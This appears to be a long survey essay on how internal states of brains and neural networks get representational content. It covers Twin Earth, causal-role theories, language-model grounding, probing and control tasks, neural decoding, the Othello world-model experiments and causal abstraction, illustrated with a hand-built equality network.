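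In 1975 Hilary Putnam described Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes is XYZ, a different compound from H₂O. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry, an Earthling and her double on Twin Earth both use the word "water". Putnam held that the Earthling's word refers to H₂O and her double's to XYZ. (Human bodies contain water, so the two can't be exact duplicates, but philosophers usually ignore this.) Later writers extended the argument from words to thoughts. If they are right, two people can have the same internal states, with the same causal relations among them, and still think about different things.

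In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) argue that the contents of AI systems also depend on external facts. They imagine a neural network called SmartCredit, which gives a mortgage applicant named Lucie a credit score of 550. The bank shows her the network's ten layers of 128 units and roughly 150,000 connections, but none of this explains why "550" is an assessment of her creditworthiness. With different training data, the same starting network could have ended up assessing political affiliation or favourite films. They compare looking for content in the computation to looking for a banknote's value in its threads and molecules, when the note is valuable because of how people use it.

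This analogy fits the score better than the steps that lead to it. Lucie also points to a unit in the middle of the network that has produced the number 13,483 and asks what that number means. Facts about banks and borrowers can make 550 a credit score, but we can't learn from them whether this unit tracks her income, her late payments or nothing in particular. To answer her, we would have to find out what affects the unit and what it affects. Cappelen and Dever grant that internal states may help determine content. They also describe a short program that tests whether 5009 is prime by trying to divide it by every smaller whole number from 2 up, and they accept that its output is about primeness because of how the program computes it. A gate that compares two values is more like this program than like the credit score.

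Role theorists usually answer Putnam by including causes and effects outside the head in the role, as Block's "long-armed" version does. H₂O causes the Earthling's thoughts about "water", and those thoughts lead her to drink H₂O, while XYZ is both what causes her double's thoughts and what they lead the double to drink. The two sets of thoughts have different long-armed roles, so their contents can differ too.

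The reply works, but someone who knew every weight in a network would still not know its states' long-armed roles. Knowing those roles would also not settle which link in a long causal chain is the content, which was the problem in the frog example. Both problems affect B2 less because the outside world affects it only through the circuit's inputs. If the cameras pointed at masks instead of faces, B2 would be about masks but would still mean that two of them match.

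### Holism

A state's role consists of its relations to other states, which have roles of their own. In the early 1990s Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that if a state's whole role fixes its content, a change anywhere in the system changes the content of every state. Someone who learns that whales are mammals would come to mean something new by "whale", and so by "sea", "ship" and everything else she connects with whales. Two people with different beliefs would have no concepts in common, so they could not even disagree. Each training step in a neural network adjusts weights throughout the system, so it would give every state a new content. Two networks that started from different random weights would never represent the same thing.

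The natural answer is that only some relations matter to meaning. Being unmarried seems to be part of what "bachelor" means, whereas being untidy does not. But Fodor and Lepore doubted that anyone could draw this line in a principled way, and W. V. Quine's well-known attack on the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact supports their doubt.

An algorithm offers a way to decide which causal relations determine the content of a state like B2. B2's rule refers only to A3 and A4, and C's rule refers only to B1 and B2. If a fault leaves B1 stuck at 1, many of the circuit's outputs will be wrong, but neither rule has changed, so B2 still represents whether the faces match. Replacing the last gate with an AND gate, so that the circuit outputs "yes" only if both pairs match, would change B2's effects, but B2 would carry the same information and C would still use it. Two networks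 with quite different weights can also share a content if each has a state that plays B2's part in the algorithm.

This reply moves the problem to the choice of algorithm. A large network performs many tasks, and one state may belong to a different algorithm for each. Even for a single task, a more detailed algorithm would bring back relations that the simple one left out. Still, "Which algorithm does the network run?" is a better question than "Which of a person's beliefs define her words?", because experiments can help to answer the first. The causal-role view needed a standard for choosing algorithms anyway, to explain how B2 could make ordinary errors.

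### Whether content can explain use

We often explain what people do by what their internal states represent. For example, a person reaches for a glass because she represents it as being in front of her. Bernache Maldonado (2025), in *An epiphenomenalist argument against output theories of mental content*, argues that theories on which a state's effects fix its content can't support such explanations. If a state has its content because of its effects, the content can't explain why the state has those effects. He concludes that content is a by-product of the physical processes behind thought. His objection doesn't depend on content being indeterminate or too abstract to cause anything.

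Purely upstream theories escape this objection. In Fodor's, a state means "cow" if cows reliably cause it and its links to other causes depend on its link to cows, but not the other way round. The state has this content whether or not anything uses it. But Bernache Maldonado thinks such theories have a matching problem: they must explain why a state that means "cow" has effects appropriate to cows. Only the state's physical properties cause those effects, so something must make the effects match the content. If the content plays no part in that process, it again has no effect.

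Bernache Maldonado includes Shea's theory among his targets, although it also uses upstream correlations. His reason is that a state correlates with too many things for its content to be fixed before the system performs a task. He reads Shea fairly, but a correlation can exist before anything uses it. Suppose that, early in a network's training on hierarchical equality, some state happens to be high when two faces match, and nothing yet depends on it. Training then strengthens the link from this state to the output, because relying on the correlation improves the answers. The upstream part of the state's eventual content thus helps explain how the network came to use that state.

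Bernache Maldonado could reply that a bare correlation is not yet content. He would be right, so the objection does limit what content can explain. A state's content cannot explain the use that first gave it that content, but it may still explain later successes. Once the state represents whether faces match, its accuracy about a new pair of faces helps to explain why the network answers correctly. The version of the view that doesn't appeal to history gives a similar answer. The wiring, rather than B2's content, explains why C depends on B2. But B2's content does explain why C is right, since C is right because B2 was right about the faces.

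Robert Cummins and colleagues use learning to argue for the opposite conclusion, that content comes before use. A network learns to use states it already has, and we count its early answers as errors. Cummins and colleagues infer that the states had content before the network learned to use them. Bernache Maldonado rightly rejects this inference. The early answers may be errors only in the sense that they fail the task, and they can fail it even if the network's internal states have no content.

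Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski argue that the resemblance between an animal's internal map and its surroundings is a cause of the animal's success, because success rises and falls as we change the resemblance. Bernache Maldonado persuasively responds that the same is true of parts that represent nothing. For example, if we shorten a clock's pendulum, the clock runs fast, and we could correct it by moving it somewhere with weaker gravity. The clock keeps time only if its pendulum fits the local gravity, but the pendulum doesn't represent gravity. So if performance worsens when we damage the fit between an internal state and the world, we have not yet shown that the state is a representation.

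### Content as a gloss

Shea asked what contents add to a complete wiring diagram. Egan argues in *How to Think about Mental Content* that the scientific theory itself doesn't need contents such as "edge". In one of her examples, from David Marr's theory of vision, a filter takes in the light intensity at each point of an image and calculates how the intensity changes across the image. Sharp changes often mark the edges of objects. The filter would compute the same mathematical function even if it were part of the ear, or if light behaved differently.

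Egan therefore separates two kinds of content. The filter's states have *mathematical content*, since its inputs represent numbers and its outputs represent the result of a calculation on them. This content is essential to the theory. *Cognitive content*, such as "edge", belongs to what she calls an intentional gloss, which connects the theory to the ability we wanted to explain. The theory itself contains the function, the algorithm, and relevant facts about the environment, such as the tendency of sharp changes in light to occur at the boundaries of objects. Egan thinks these are enough to explain how the animal sees. What counts as an error also depends on the ability we have in mind. When a shadow in dim light produces the "edge" response, the filter has calculated the same function as always, but we call the result a misrepresentation because it doesn't help the animal see.

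Egan uses her own version of Twin Earth to show how much of the gloss is a matter of convenience. A visual mechanism called Visua has states that vary with edges. On a planet where light behaves differently, the states of its physical duplicate vary with shadows, which are just as useful for seeing there. Someone writing a textbook for both planets could say that both mechanisms represent "edgedows", a property that includes edges and shadows. This would be as accurate as saying "edge" on one planet and "shadow" on the other, but readers would find it tiresome. Egan treats the frog in the same way, since we might say "fly" to explain how the frog fits into its habitat and "small dark moving thing" to explain how its eyes work.

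In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Heemskerk (2025) defends content by accepting Egan's conditions for it to be explanatory. Scientists must distinguish internal states partly by their contents, so that a change of content would be a change in the system, and natural facts, rather than readers' needs, must fix those contents. He argues that Le Chang and Doris Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition in macaques meets both. They described each face by 50 numbers, 25 for its shape (such as the height of the eyes) and 25 for its appearance (such as skin texture). Each cell they recorded behaved as if it multiplied these numbers by a set of weights and added up the results. In some brain regions most cells responded to shape, and in another most responded to appearance. Since both types of cell use the same formula, Heemskerk says that they differ only in content.

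This argument is not convincing on its own. Two sums with different weights are different mathematical functions, so Egan can distinguish the cells without mentioning content. Heemskerk replies that no mathematical principle sets the weights, which record how the cell responds to features of real faces. But Egan's theory proper already includes facts about which external features a state varies with.

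Heemskerk's argument about which of those facts matter is stronger. Faces usually appear with hands, so a cell that varies with faces also varies with hands, but hands play no part in recognising a face. He proposes that a state can represent only what earlier stages can detect and later stages can decode. He imagines a cell that fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, connected to cells that treat any rate above 50 as 50. A scientist could read the colour from the first cell, but the animal could not use the difference. This limit on content comes from the animal's wiring, not from anyone's interest in it.

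Detection and decoding are the upstream and downstream parts of a causal role, so Heemskerk's proposal supports the view that role constrains content. But it doesn't answer the case of Visua, because Visua and its duplicate detect and decode in the same way. Heemskerk accepts that some indeterminacy will remain, and he concedes that calling these cells representations of "faces" is only a gloss, since they represent "shape" in Chang and Tsao's technical sense. His view is therefore closer to Egan's than it first appears. The two differ mainly over whether the contents that remain after these concessions are precise enough to be explanatory.

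The ambiguous gate is also a problem for Egan. If "edge" belongs to the gloss because another reading would serve equally well, then so does "AND". She could give up mathematical content too and describe only the physical states and their causal relations. But she values mathematical descriptions because they reveal what different mechanisms have in common. In her example, the brain may subtract one vector from another to plan a reach for an object, as a mariner could to plot a course to buried treasure. A purely physical description of the brain would miss this similarity.

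### Language models trained on text

If a system's internal states get their content from its inputs and outputs, it seems hard to explain how a language model trained only on text could represent anything other than text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this problem in 2020 with a thought experiment about a superintelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two castaways on separate islands. The octopus learns the patterns in their messages well enough to cut the cable and reply in place of one of them. It has never encountered a coconut, so it is hard to believe that its signals are about coconuts.

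Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models can nevertheless represent things beyond text, though they do not claim that such models understand anything. Their argument concerns *referential grounding*, which connects a representation to the thing it represents. Researchers also use "grounding" for links between words and sensory representations, links among words, agreement between speakers, and links to a database, but these connect representations only to other representations. Cojocariu's (2026) *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

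The final version of the argument, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Language models can meet the first condition indirectly, because what people write reflects the world. Similarly, most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because of what others have told them.

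The second condition is harder to meet. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text, and success depends only on what the text says. Many models then go through fine-tuning, in which people rank answers partly on whether they are true. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this gives a model the function of producing true statements, so that a false one counts as a misrepresentation. More tentatively, they suggest that pre-training can be enough in domains such as board games, where the best way to predict the next move may be to keep track of the board.

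On this view, cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for representational content. CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, doesn't qualify because its training never rewarded it for being right about the world. Connecting a language model to a robot doesn't help either if the robot's successes and failures never affect the model's training. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that some newer robot systems do learn from images, movements and actions together, which makes them better candidates.

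A weakness of their argument from fine-tuning is that raters reward the answers they believe, so training will favour any mistake they all share. The model's states may therefore have the function of tracking what the raters think rather than how things are, much as the magnets in Dretske's bacteria may have the function of detecting magnetic north rather than oxygen-free sediment. One could reply that developers use raters' opinions only to get at the truth, but that reply relies on the developers' purposes, which are even further from the model's internal causal roles than its training history is.

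A model's internal states might also gain content by resembling the world. For instance, words for similar colours tend to produce similar patterns of activity in language models. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns that such correspondences are easy to find, and that this one may exist only because people use words for similar colours in similar ways. A correspondence can give the model's states content only if later processing responds to the relations among those states and the correspondence helps to explain the model's success.

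There is some evidence that later processing does respond to such relations. Williams cites an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who took the change that a model makes to its internal activity when it goes from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same change when the model was about to output "China" made it output "Beijing" instead. The method had no effect in 37% of cases.

Whether a model's answer is correct depends on its task. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong if its task was to state the truth, but right if its task was to predict what people write. According to Williams, a model's training determines its task, so a pre-trained model and a fine-tuned one could use exactly the same mechanism for naming capitals and give the same answer, but only one of them would be wrong. Internal causal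 role can't account for that difference.

Knowing a model's task doesn't settle what its intermediate states represent, because the model might track real geography in order to predict text. To find out, Williams proposes altering the internal states to correspond more closely either to real country-capital pairs or to the pairs people most often write together, then comparing which change improves performance more. The two sets probably differ, since people may well mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra.

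Chen and colleagues did part of this in 2023. They shifted two models' internal states for city names away from the values that matched the cities' real locations, and the models became worse at naming the countries the cities were in. But they did not try the corresponding change to the word statistics. They also scored the answers for truth, although neither model had been fine-tuned with human feedback. Their result therefore does not show whether the models relied on where cities are or on how people write about them.

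## Decoding and disruption studies in brains and networks

Decoding studies look for information in a system's internal activity, while disruption studies alter that activity to find out what depends on it. Chen and colleagues changed two models' internal states for city names and then checked the models' answers. A correlation between those states and the cities' locations would not have shown that the models used this information.

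Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, connects both kinds of study to the philosophical debate. She gives three criteria for saying that a pattern of activity in a network represents a property of the inputs in a particular task:

1. Information: the activity carries information about the property.
2. Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
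3. Misrepresentation: the activity could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

Harding gives an example involving BERT, a language model from 2018. Suppose BERT rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that BERT has treated "waltzes" as a verb. A decoding study can show whether BERT's internal activity carries information about parts of speech. To test whether BERT uses this information, the researcher removes it and checks whether BERT gets worse at judging grammar. To test for misrepresentation, she alters the activity for this one sentence so that it indicates that "waltzes" is a noun. If BERT then rates the sentence as more acceptable, the original activity was misrepresenting the word.

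The disruption must also have the right kind of effect. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If we remove the information that the subject is singular, the two probabilities should move towards 50%. If the model switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", its answer may be worse, but we have no evidence that it was using the information about number. Harding therefore requires an edit to leave information about other properties roughly unchanged. Researchers can check this for the properties they think of and compare the edit with a random one of the same size. They can't check every property, so the evidence for use comes in degrees.

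### What a probe can show

A probe is a classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a network's internal activity. For example, to look for information about whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, they run the network on many sentences, record the activity of one layer, and label each recording with the correct answer. They then train the probe on some of the recordings, without changing the network, and test it on the rest.

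Harding measures the information by how much the activity reduces our uncertainty about the property:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here Z is the property and h is the activity. H(Z) is our uncertainty about the property before we see the activity, and H(Z | h) is our uncertainty after. The standard measure of a probe's error, averaged over all inputs, can't fall below H(Z | h), so the activity must carry at least H(Z) minus that error in information about the property. A high error doesn't show that the information is absent, since a better probe might find it.

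This formula does not depend on what the network does next. In the hierarchical equality task, for example, the input values A3 and A4 together determine whether the two faces match, so a sufficiently powerful probe could read "match" from the input layer by comparing the faces itself, before the network has compared them.

A linear probe could not do this. It can only compute a weighted sum, such as a + bA3 + cA4, and answer "match" when the sum is above some threshold. The scores for the two matching pairs, (0, 0) and (1, 1), add up to 2a + b + c, and so do the scores for the two pairs that differ. The matching pairs therefore can't both score above the threshold while the other two score below it. If a linear probe can read "match" perfectly from a later layer, an earlier part of the network must have already computed part of the comparison.

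Even a simple probe may detect a different property from the one the researcher intended. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, discusses an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to separate true statements from false ones using the internal activity of the language model LLaMA. The probes reached accuracies between 72% and 97%, but accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, in some cases to below chance. The probes had probably learned a property that correlated with truth in the original statements.

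### How powerful a probe may be

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They took an ordinary task, labelling each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, and paired it with a control task in which every word in the vocabulary has a randomly chosen label. If "cat" gets label 17, it keeps label 17 in every sentence. These labels contain no grammatical information, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

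They applied this test to the first layer of ELMo, another language model from 2018:

| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One intermediate layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One intermediate layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally good at parts of speech, but the one with 1,000 units is also very good at learning arbitrary labels. Its success is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo had already sorted the words by part of speech. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words may be easier to identify from the first layer,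 which helps a probe to memorise.

Accuracy on a control task depends on the network as well as the probe, because a probe can attach an arbitrary label to "cat" only if it can recognise "cat" from the network's activity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random part-of-speech labels fell substantially when the probes read from a network with random weights instead of a trained one.

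Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the search for weak probes. If the aim is to measure how much information the activity carries, the best-performing probe gives the closest estimate, however complex it is. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, because it is a large part of knowing a language.

Their argument implies that BERT's activity carries exactly as much information about grammar as the input sentence does. Two different sentences will almost never produce exactly the same numbers inside BERT, so in principle one could work back from the numbers to the sentence. On this measure, nobody needs an experiment to find out whether grammatical information is there, and its presence is no evidence of what BERT has learned.

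Pimentel and colleagues tested powerful probes in eleven languages, comparing BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. For parts of speech, the estimates of information were higher for BERT in only five languages, and by less than 9%. For grammatical relations between words, they were higher for BERT in all eleven, but by at most about 12%. The theory implies that BERT can't contain less information than fastText, so the lower estimates in six languages must reflect the difficulty of extracting it from limited data. They conclude that researchers should study how easy information is to extract. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes one such measure, which accounts for both a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it.

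The two sides are mostly answering different questions. We should use the best available probe to estimate the total information in a layer, but finding out whether later layers could use that information requires a probe that does nothing those layers couldn't do. Harding treats probes of the second kind as stand-ins for the rest of the network. She suggests preferring linear probes and the smallest ones that work, though she considers both preferences open to revision because later layers can also carry out non-linear steps. No single probe is sure to match what the network does, so her test for whether the network uses the information requires an edit that reduces the information available to every plausible probe.

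A good stand-in still shows only that information is available. Baker and colleagues call information *usable* when it bears on the system's goals or comes in a format that later stages could process, and *used* when it actually affects those stages. They illustrate why the difference matters for error with someone who wears prism glasses that flip her view. She reaches left for an object on her right, although her visual system carries as much information about its position as before. If representing were only carrying information, she would not be misrepresenting the object's position.

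Considering usefulness lets us describe some states as errors. For instance, if the task is to find other people, a brain state that normally responds to faces is an error when it responds to an electrical outlet. Looking at actual use lets us trace a particular mistake to the state that caused it. It also lets us recognise misuse, in which a state carries good information but later stages act on it wrongly, as may happen with the glasses. But if we insist on actual use, we ignore states that matter only for learning. Someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by its sound can't yet use it to understand anybody, but it may help her learn the language later.

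### Reading and disturbing brains

Neuroscientists use decoders in much the same way. In a typical study, volunteers look at stripes tilted in one of two directions while a scanner measures blood oxygen in many small blocks of brain tissue, called voxels. Researchers then train a linear classifier to identify the tilt from the pattern across voxels. This can reveal information that disappears when we average activity over a region. In 2001, James Haxby and colleagues showed that they could still decode information about faces after excluding the fusiform face area, the region best known for responding to faces.

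In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticise what they call the "decoder's dictum", which researchers often rely on. It holds that if we can decode information from a pattern of activity, we have strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They argue that the dictum is false, even if information determines content, because we rarely know which information the classifier relied on.

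Their main example is the primary visual cortex, or V1, where neuroscientists understand fairly well how cells encode the tilt of a line. Cells that respond most to similar tilts sit together in columns, on a scale of about 2 millimetres in humans. A typical voxel is wider than that, so it should blur the columns together, yet classifiers can still decode the tilt. They may be using slight imbalances in which columns each voxel covers, large-scale biases in how V1 maps the visual field, or activity caused by the edges of the image. A classifier will use any such difference, whether or not the brain uses it.

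Decoding can even point to the wrong region. Most cells in area MT respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1, but classifiers decode motion more reliably from V1. Ritchie and colleagues conclude that decoding in such cases has little to do with how the brain encodes motion. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* makes a similar point with a simulation that decoded binary codes for numbers from features of their decimal form. The decoding worked because the two systems map onto each other systematically, so its success did not show which one the simulated brain used.

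Statistical models can separate some of these possibilities. *The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020) describes how researchers include several correlated features in one model and estimate what each contributes to a cell's activity. This is better than testing one feature at a time, but the cell may be responding to a feature that nobody included. The method also examines only what makes the cell fire, so it can't establish what effect the firing has.

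Andrew Parker and William Newsome proposed a stricter standard for calling neural activity a perceptual representation. As Baker and colleagues report it, manipulating the activity should change the subject's judgments, and preventing it should impair perception. Area MT meets the first requirement, since intervening there changes monkeys' decisions about which way a field of dots is moving. There is similar evidence for the fusiform face area, where electrical stimulation produces face-like experiences and damage impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities.

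These results are much stronger evidence than decoding alone, but they do not establish exactly what the cells represent. Poldrack notes that the face area also became active when car experts looked at cars and when birdwatchers looked at birds, which led some researchers to think that it handles expert recognition more generally. The effects of stimulation and damage favour a special connection with faces, but both usually affect large groups of cells at once, so they can't show what any smaller group represents. A stroke can also disrupt behaviour in ways unrelated to what the damaged cells represented. These questions are easier to study in artificial networks, where researchers can record every unit and change any combination of them.

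### The Othello network

The best-known attempt to combine decoding and disruption used the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Because a disc may change colour several times, a list of the moves so far doesn't directly show which moves are legal.

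In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues published a study of a small language model trained on millions of Othello games. Each game was a list of moves, such as "A4, E6, B3", with no rules and no picture of the board. The model learned to predict the next move, and at its best 99.99% of its moves were legal. The researchers then trained it again on games that left out a quarter of the possible openings and everything that followed from them. On ordinary games, which included many of these missing positions, 99.98% of its moves were still legal, so it could not have been looking up games it had memorised.

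Li's group next trained probes to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty from the model's internal activations. Linear probes had error rates of about 20%. Probes with one intermediate layer had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% when they read from a model with random weights. This difference shows that the stronger probes were not simply working out the board from the moves by themselves.

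To test whether the model used this information, the researchers picked a disc and adjusted the model's activity until the probe reported the opposite colour. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. They ran 1,000 such tests, half of them with altered boards that no legal game could produce. Without the edit, the predictions averaged about 2.7 mistakes for reachable boards and 2.6 for unreachable ones, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones. After the edit, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06. The edit therefore led the model to predict moves for the altered board instead of the real one.

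This is good evidence that the model uses the state. If the edit had merely damaged the model's other information, its predictions should have become worse in general, but they fitted a specific new position almost perfectly. The experiment also runs Harding's test for misrepresentation in reverse, in that the researchers made an accurate state wrong, rather than correcting a wrong one, and got the mistakes they expected.

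The earlier linear probes did poorly because their labels were "black" and "white". Later in 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on the same model with the labels "mine" and "yours", meaning the player about to move and the opponent, and these probes succeeded. The model has to predict moves for both sides, and the rule for a legal move is the same for each when the board is described from the mover's point of view.

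A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is about to move, or if it is "yours" and white is about to move. So we can recover its colour only by checking whether two facts agree. Like "do the faces match?", this is a comparison that no linear probe can make. The stronger probes computed it themselves. They decoded real information about the board, but as a variable that the model didn't encode linearly.

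Nanda's group could also flip a square from "yours" to "mine" with a simpler edit, adding a single direction to the model's activity, and the predicted moves changed to suit the new board. According to Yetman, the group also found that late in a game the model often computes its next move before it has finished computing the board. By then nearly every empty square is a legal move, so the model can usually predict a legal one without using the colours of the discs.

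In 2024, a group including Adam Karvonen and Can Rager reported that the Othello model works out the board using many narrow rules, each of which applies to a particular pattern of moves and is not always valid. In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues further trained an Othello model to output the whole board. It often got squares wrong, but the mistaken boards tended to allow the same next moves as the correct ones. These results do not undo the editing experiments, but a model can have and use a code for the board without computing it by any simple algorithm, and the code may be only as accurate as its task requires.

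The history of these experiments partly supports the claim that we can use an algorithm to work out where to find the variables. Researchers can probe only for properties they have thought of, and Li's group thought of the obvious ones. The better variable makes sense once we ask how a single procedure could choose moves for both players. However, Nanda's group found it with only a better idea of what an algorithm might keep track of, without needing the full algorithm.

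### Whether a representation must be able to be wrong

Yetman proposes an alternative to Harding's criteria. An internal state represents a feature if it meets four conditions, though Yetman does not claim that all of them are necessary:

1. The state carries information about the feature.
2. The system can exploit this information.
3. Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that minor changes in the circumstances don't upset.
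4. The state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

On Yetman's reading, the linear probe of the Othello model establishes the first two conditions and the edits establish the other two. The model's legal moves alone would not have been enough to establish them. Yetman compares the model to a driver, Maha, who collects her children from school by a route she has never taken. She may have a map, but she may also have tried every road, or have a habit of turning right that happens to lead to the school. A failed edit doesn't show that a state has no role, because another state may produce the same behaviour without it.

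Yetman applies the four conditions less convincingly to work on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a pattern in the model's activity that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held the pattern at ten times its normal maximum strength, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations and identified itself as the bridge. This shows that the pattern can affect what the model writes, but it is weaker evidence that the pattern has the same role at its usual strength, which the fourth condition seems to require.

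Unlike Yetman's account, Harding's criteria apply to a single task. Yetman thinks this makes representations explain too little, since a map of Toronto should help to explain every journey someone makes with it, not just the trip from the station to a shopping centre. The objection has some force, but Yetman's own account is also relative to circumstances. For example, BERT often classifies one sentence as following from another simply because they share words. This works on many standard tests but fails on tests designed to expose it. Yetman accepts that whether such behaviour counts as robust depends on the choice of task and environment, which Harding's approach at least makes explicit.

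The more important difference is that Yetman does not require a representation to be capable of misrepresenting. (*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which proposes conditions for belief in language models, also finds Harding's third criterion redundant for its purposes.) Yetman argues that accurate representations can produce failure and inaccurate ones can produce success. A driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver whose map is wrong about everything except the highways will do perfectly well if she stays on them. Yetman concludes that misrepresentation alone explains nothing and need not be among the criteria.

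These examples are a problem for Harding's test. If we corrected the side streets on the second driver's map, her driving would not improve, so the test would miss the errors. In the first driver's case, the fault lies in how she uses the map, as it may with the prism glasses. But the examples don't count against the criterion itself, which requires only that error be possible. We can call the second map mostly wrong only because it can be wrong. Yetman also points out, correctly, that knowledge is a representational state and can't be false. But if a person's belief turns out to be false, we say that she didn't know, and her belief was still a representation.

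An account of representation should therefore allow for error, even if no single experiment can detect every error. Otherwise, it can't distinguish a state that represents faces from one that merely responds to both faces and outlets. Yetman avoids this problem partly by leaving open how a state gets its particular content. The frog's cell, for instance, could meet all four conditions for flies and also for small dark moving things.

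Harding's test separates those two contents only after we have chosen a task. Suppose we silence the cell as a pellet goes past, so that the frog doesn't snap. The frog has done better if its task is to get food, in which case the firing would have been an error, but worse if its task is to catch small dark moving things. Harding openly stipulates the task, which is reasonable for an engineer who wants to know why a model fails at something. Someone who thinks causal role is enough for content can't rely on a stipulation, and has to find the standard of error in what the system itself computes.

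## Constructed circuits that show how an algorithm picks out causal variables

Before looking for a standard of error in what a system computes, we need to know what it takes for a system to compute one thing rather than another. Geiger, Harding and Icard answer with causal abstraction, a relation between a detailed causal model, such as a neural network, and a simpler one, such as the three-gate circuit. They illustrate it with two hand-designed systems whose rules we know completely, so we can check the definition with simple arithmetic and see where it gives strange results.

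### A network built to follow the three-gate circuit

The hand-built network performs the hierarchical equality task with two shapes and two expressions. Its input units x₁ to x₄ take the same values as A1 to A4, so the input (1, 1, 0, 1) means two diamonds, a frown and a smile. Four first-layer units then take differences and turn negative results into zero:

u₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

u₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

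u₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)

u₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

If the faces match, u₃ and u₄ are both 0. If they differ, one of the two is 1. The sum u₃ + u₄, which we can call q, is therefore 0 for matching faces and 1 for different ones. The sum u₁ + u₂, or p, does the same for the shapes. The second layer and the output depend only on these sums:

v₁ = max(0, p − q)

v₂ = max(0, q − p)

v₃ = p

v₄ = q

y = max(0, v₁ + v₂ − 0.99v₃ − 0.99v₄)

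An output of 0 means "yes" and anything above 0 means "no". There are four cases:

| Shapes | Faces | p | q | Output y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| match | differ | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | no |
| differ | match | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | no |
| differ | differ | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |

Geiger, Harding and Icard print the last two output weights as +0.99, but this must be a mistake. With plus signs, the output in the bottom row would be 1.98 and the network would give the wrong answer, "no". *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, describes a larger version of the network with a formula that subtracts both terms.

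The larger version also shows why the subtraction is needed, since v₁ + v₂ would be enough if every difference were 0 or 1. This version codes each shape as two arbitrary numbers, which puts a triangle about 1.3 away from a pentagon and 1.6 away from a square. If one pair is a triangle and a pentagon and the other is a triangle and a square, the shapes differ within both pairs, but p and q don't cancel. Subtracting almost all of p + q pushes the result below zero, so the answer is still "yes".

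### Matching states and matching interventions

Let N be the network and M the three-gate circuit. To show that M is a causal abstraction of N, we need two translations and a test.

One translation, τ, turns a complete state of the network into a complete state of the circuit. Here it copies x₁ to x₄ into A1 to A4. It sets B1 to 1 if u₁ and u₂ are equal, B2 to 1 if u₃ and u₄ are equal, and C to 1 if y is 0. It does not use the second layer.

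The other translation, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the circuit. Holding u₃ and u₄ at (0, 0) becomes holding B2 at 1, and holding them at (0, 1) or (1, 0) becomes holding B2 at 0. Some interventions on the network, such as holding u₃ fixed while u₄ varies, have no counterpart in the circuit, but every intervention on the circuit must have at least one counterpart in the network. Otherwise we could make almost any algorithm fit by leaving out the interventions where it fails.

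The test is that, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(N with i)) = Run(M with ω(i))

On the left, we intervene on the network, let it run and translate its final state. On the right, we translate the intervention first, apply it to the circuit and let the circuit run. The two results must match. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, call a general form of this equation the fundamental rule of abstraction. They report that researchers have proposed several closely related versions and haven't agreed on when to use each one. Lorenz and Tull add the strictest version themselves, which requires each separate rule of the algorithm to correspond to some arrangement of the system's parts.

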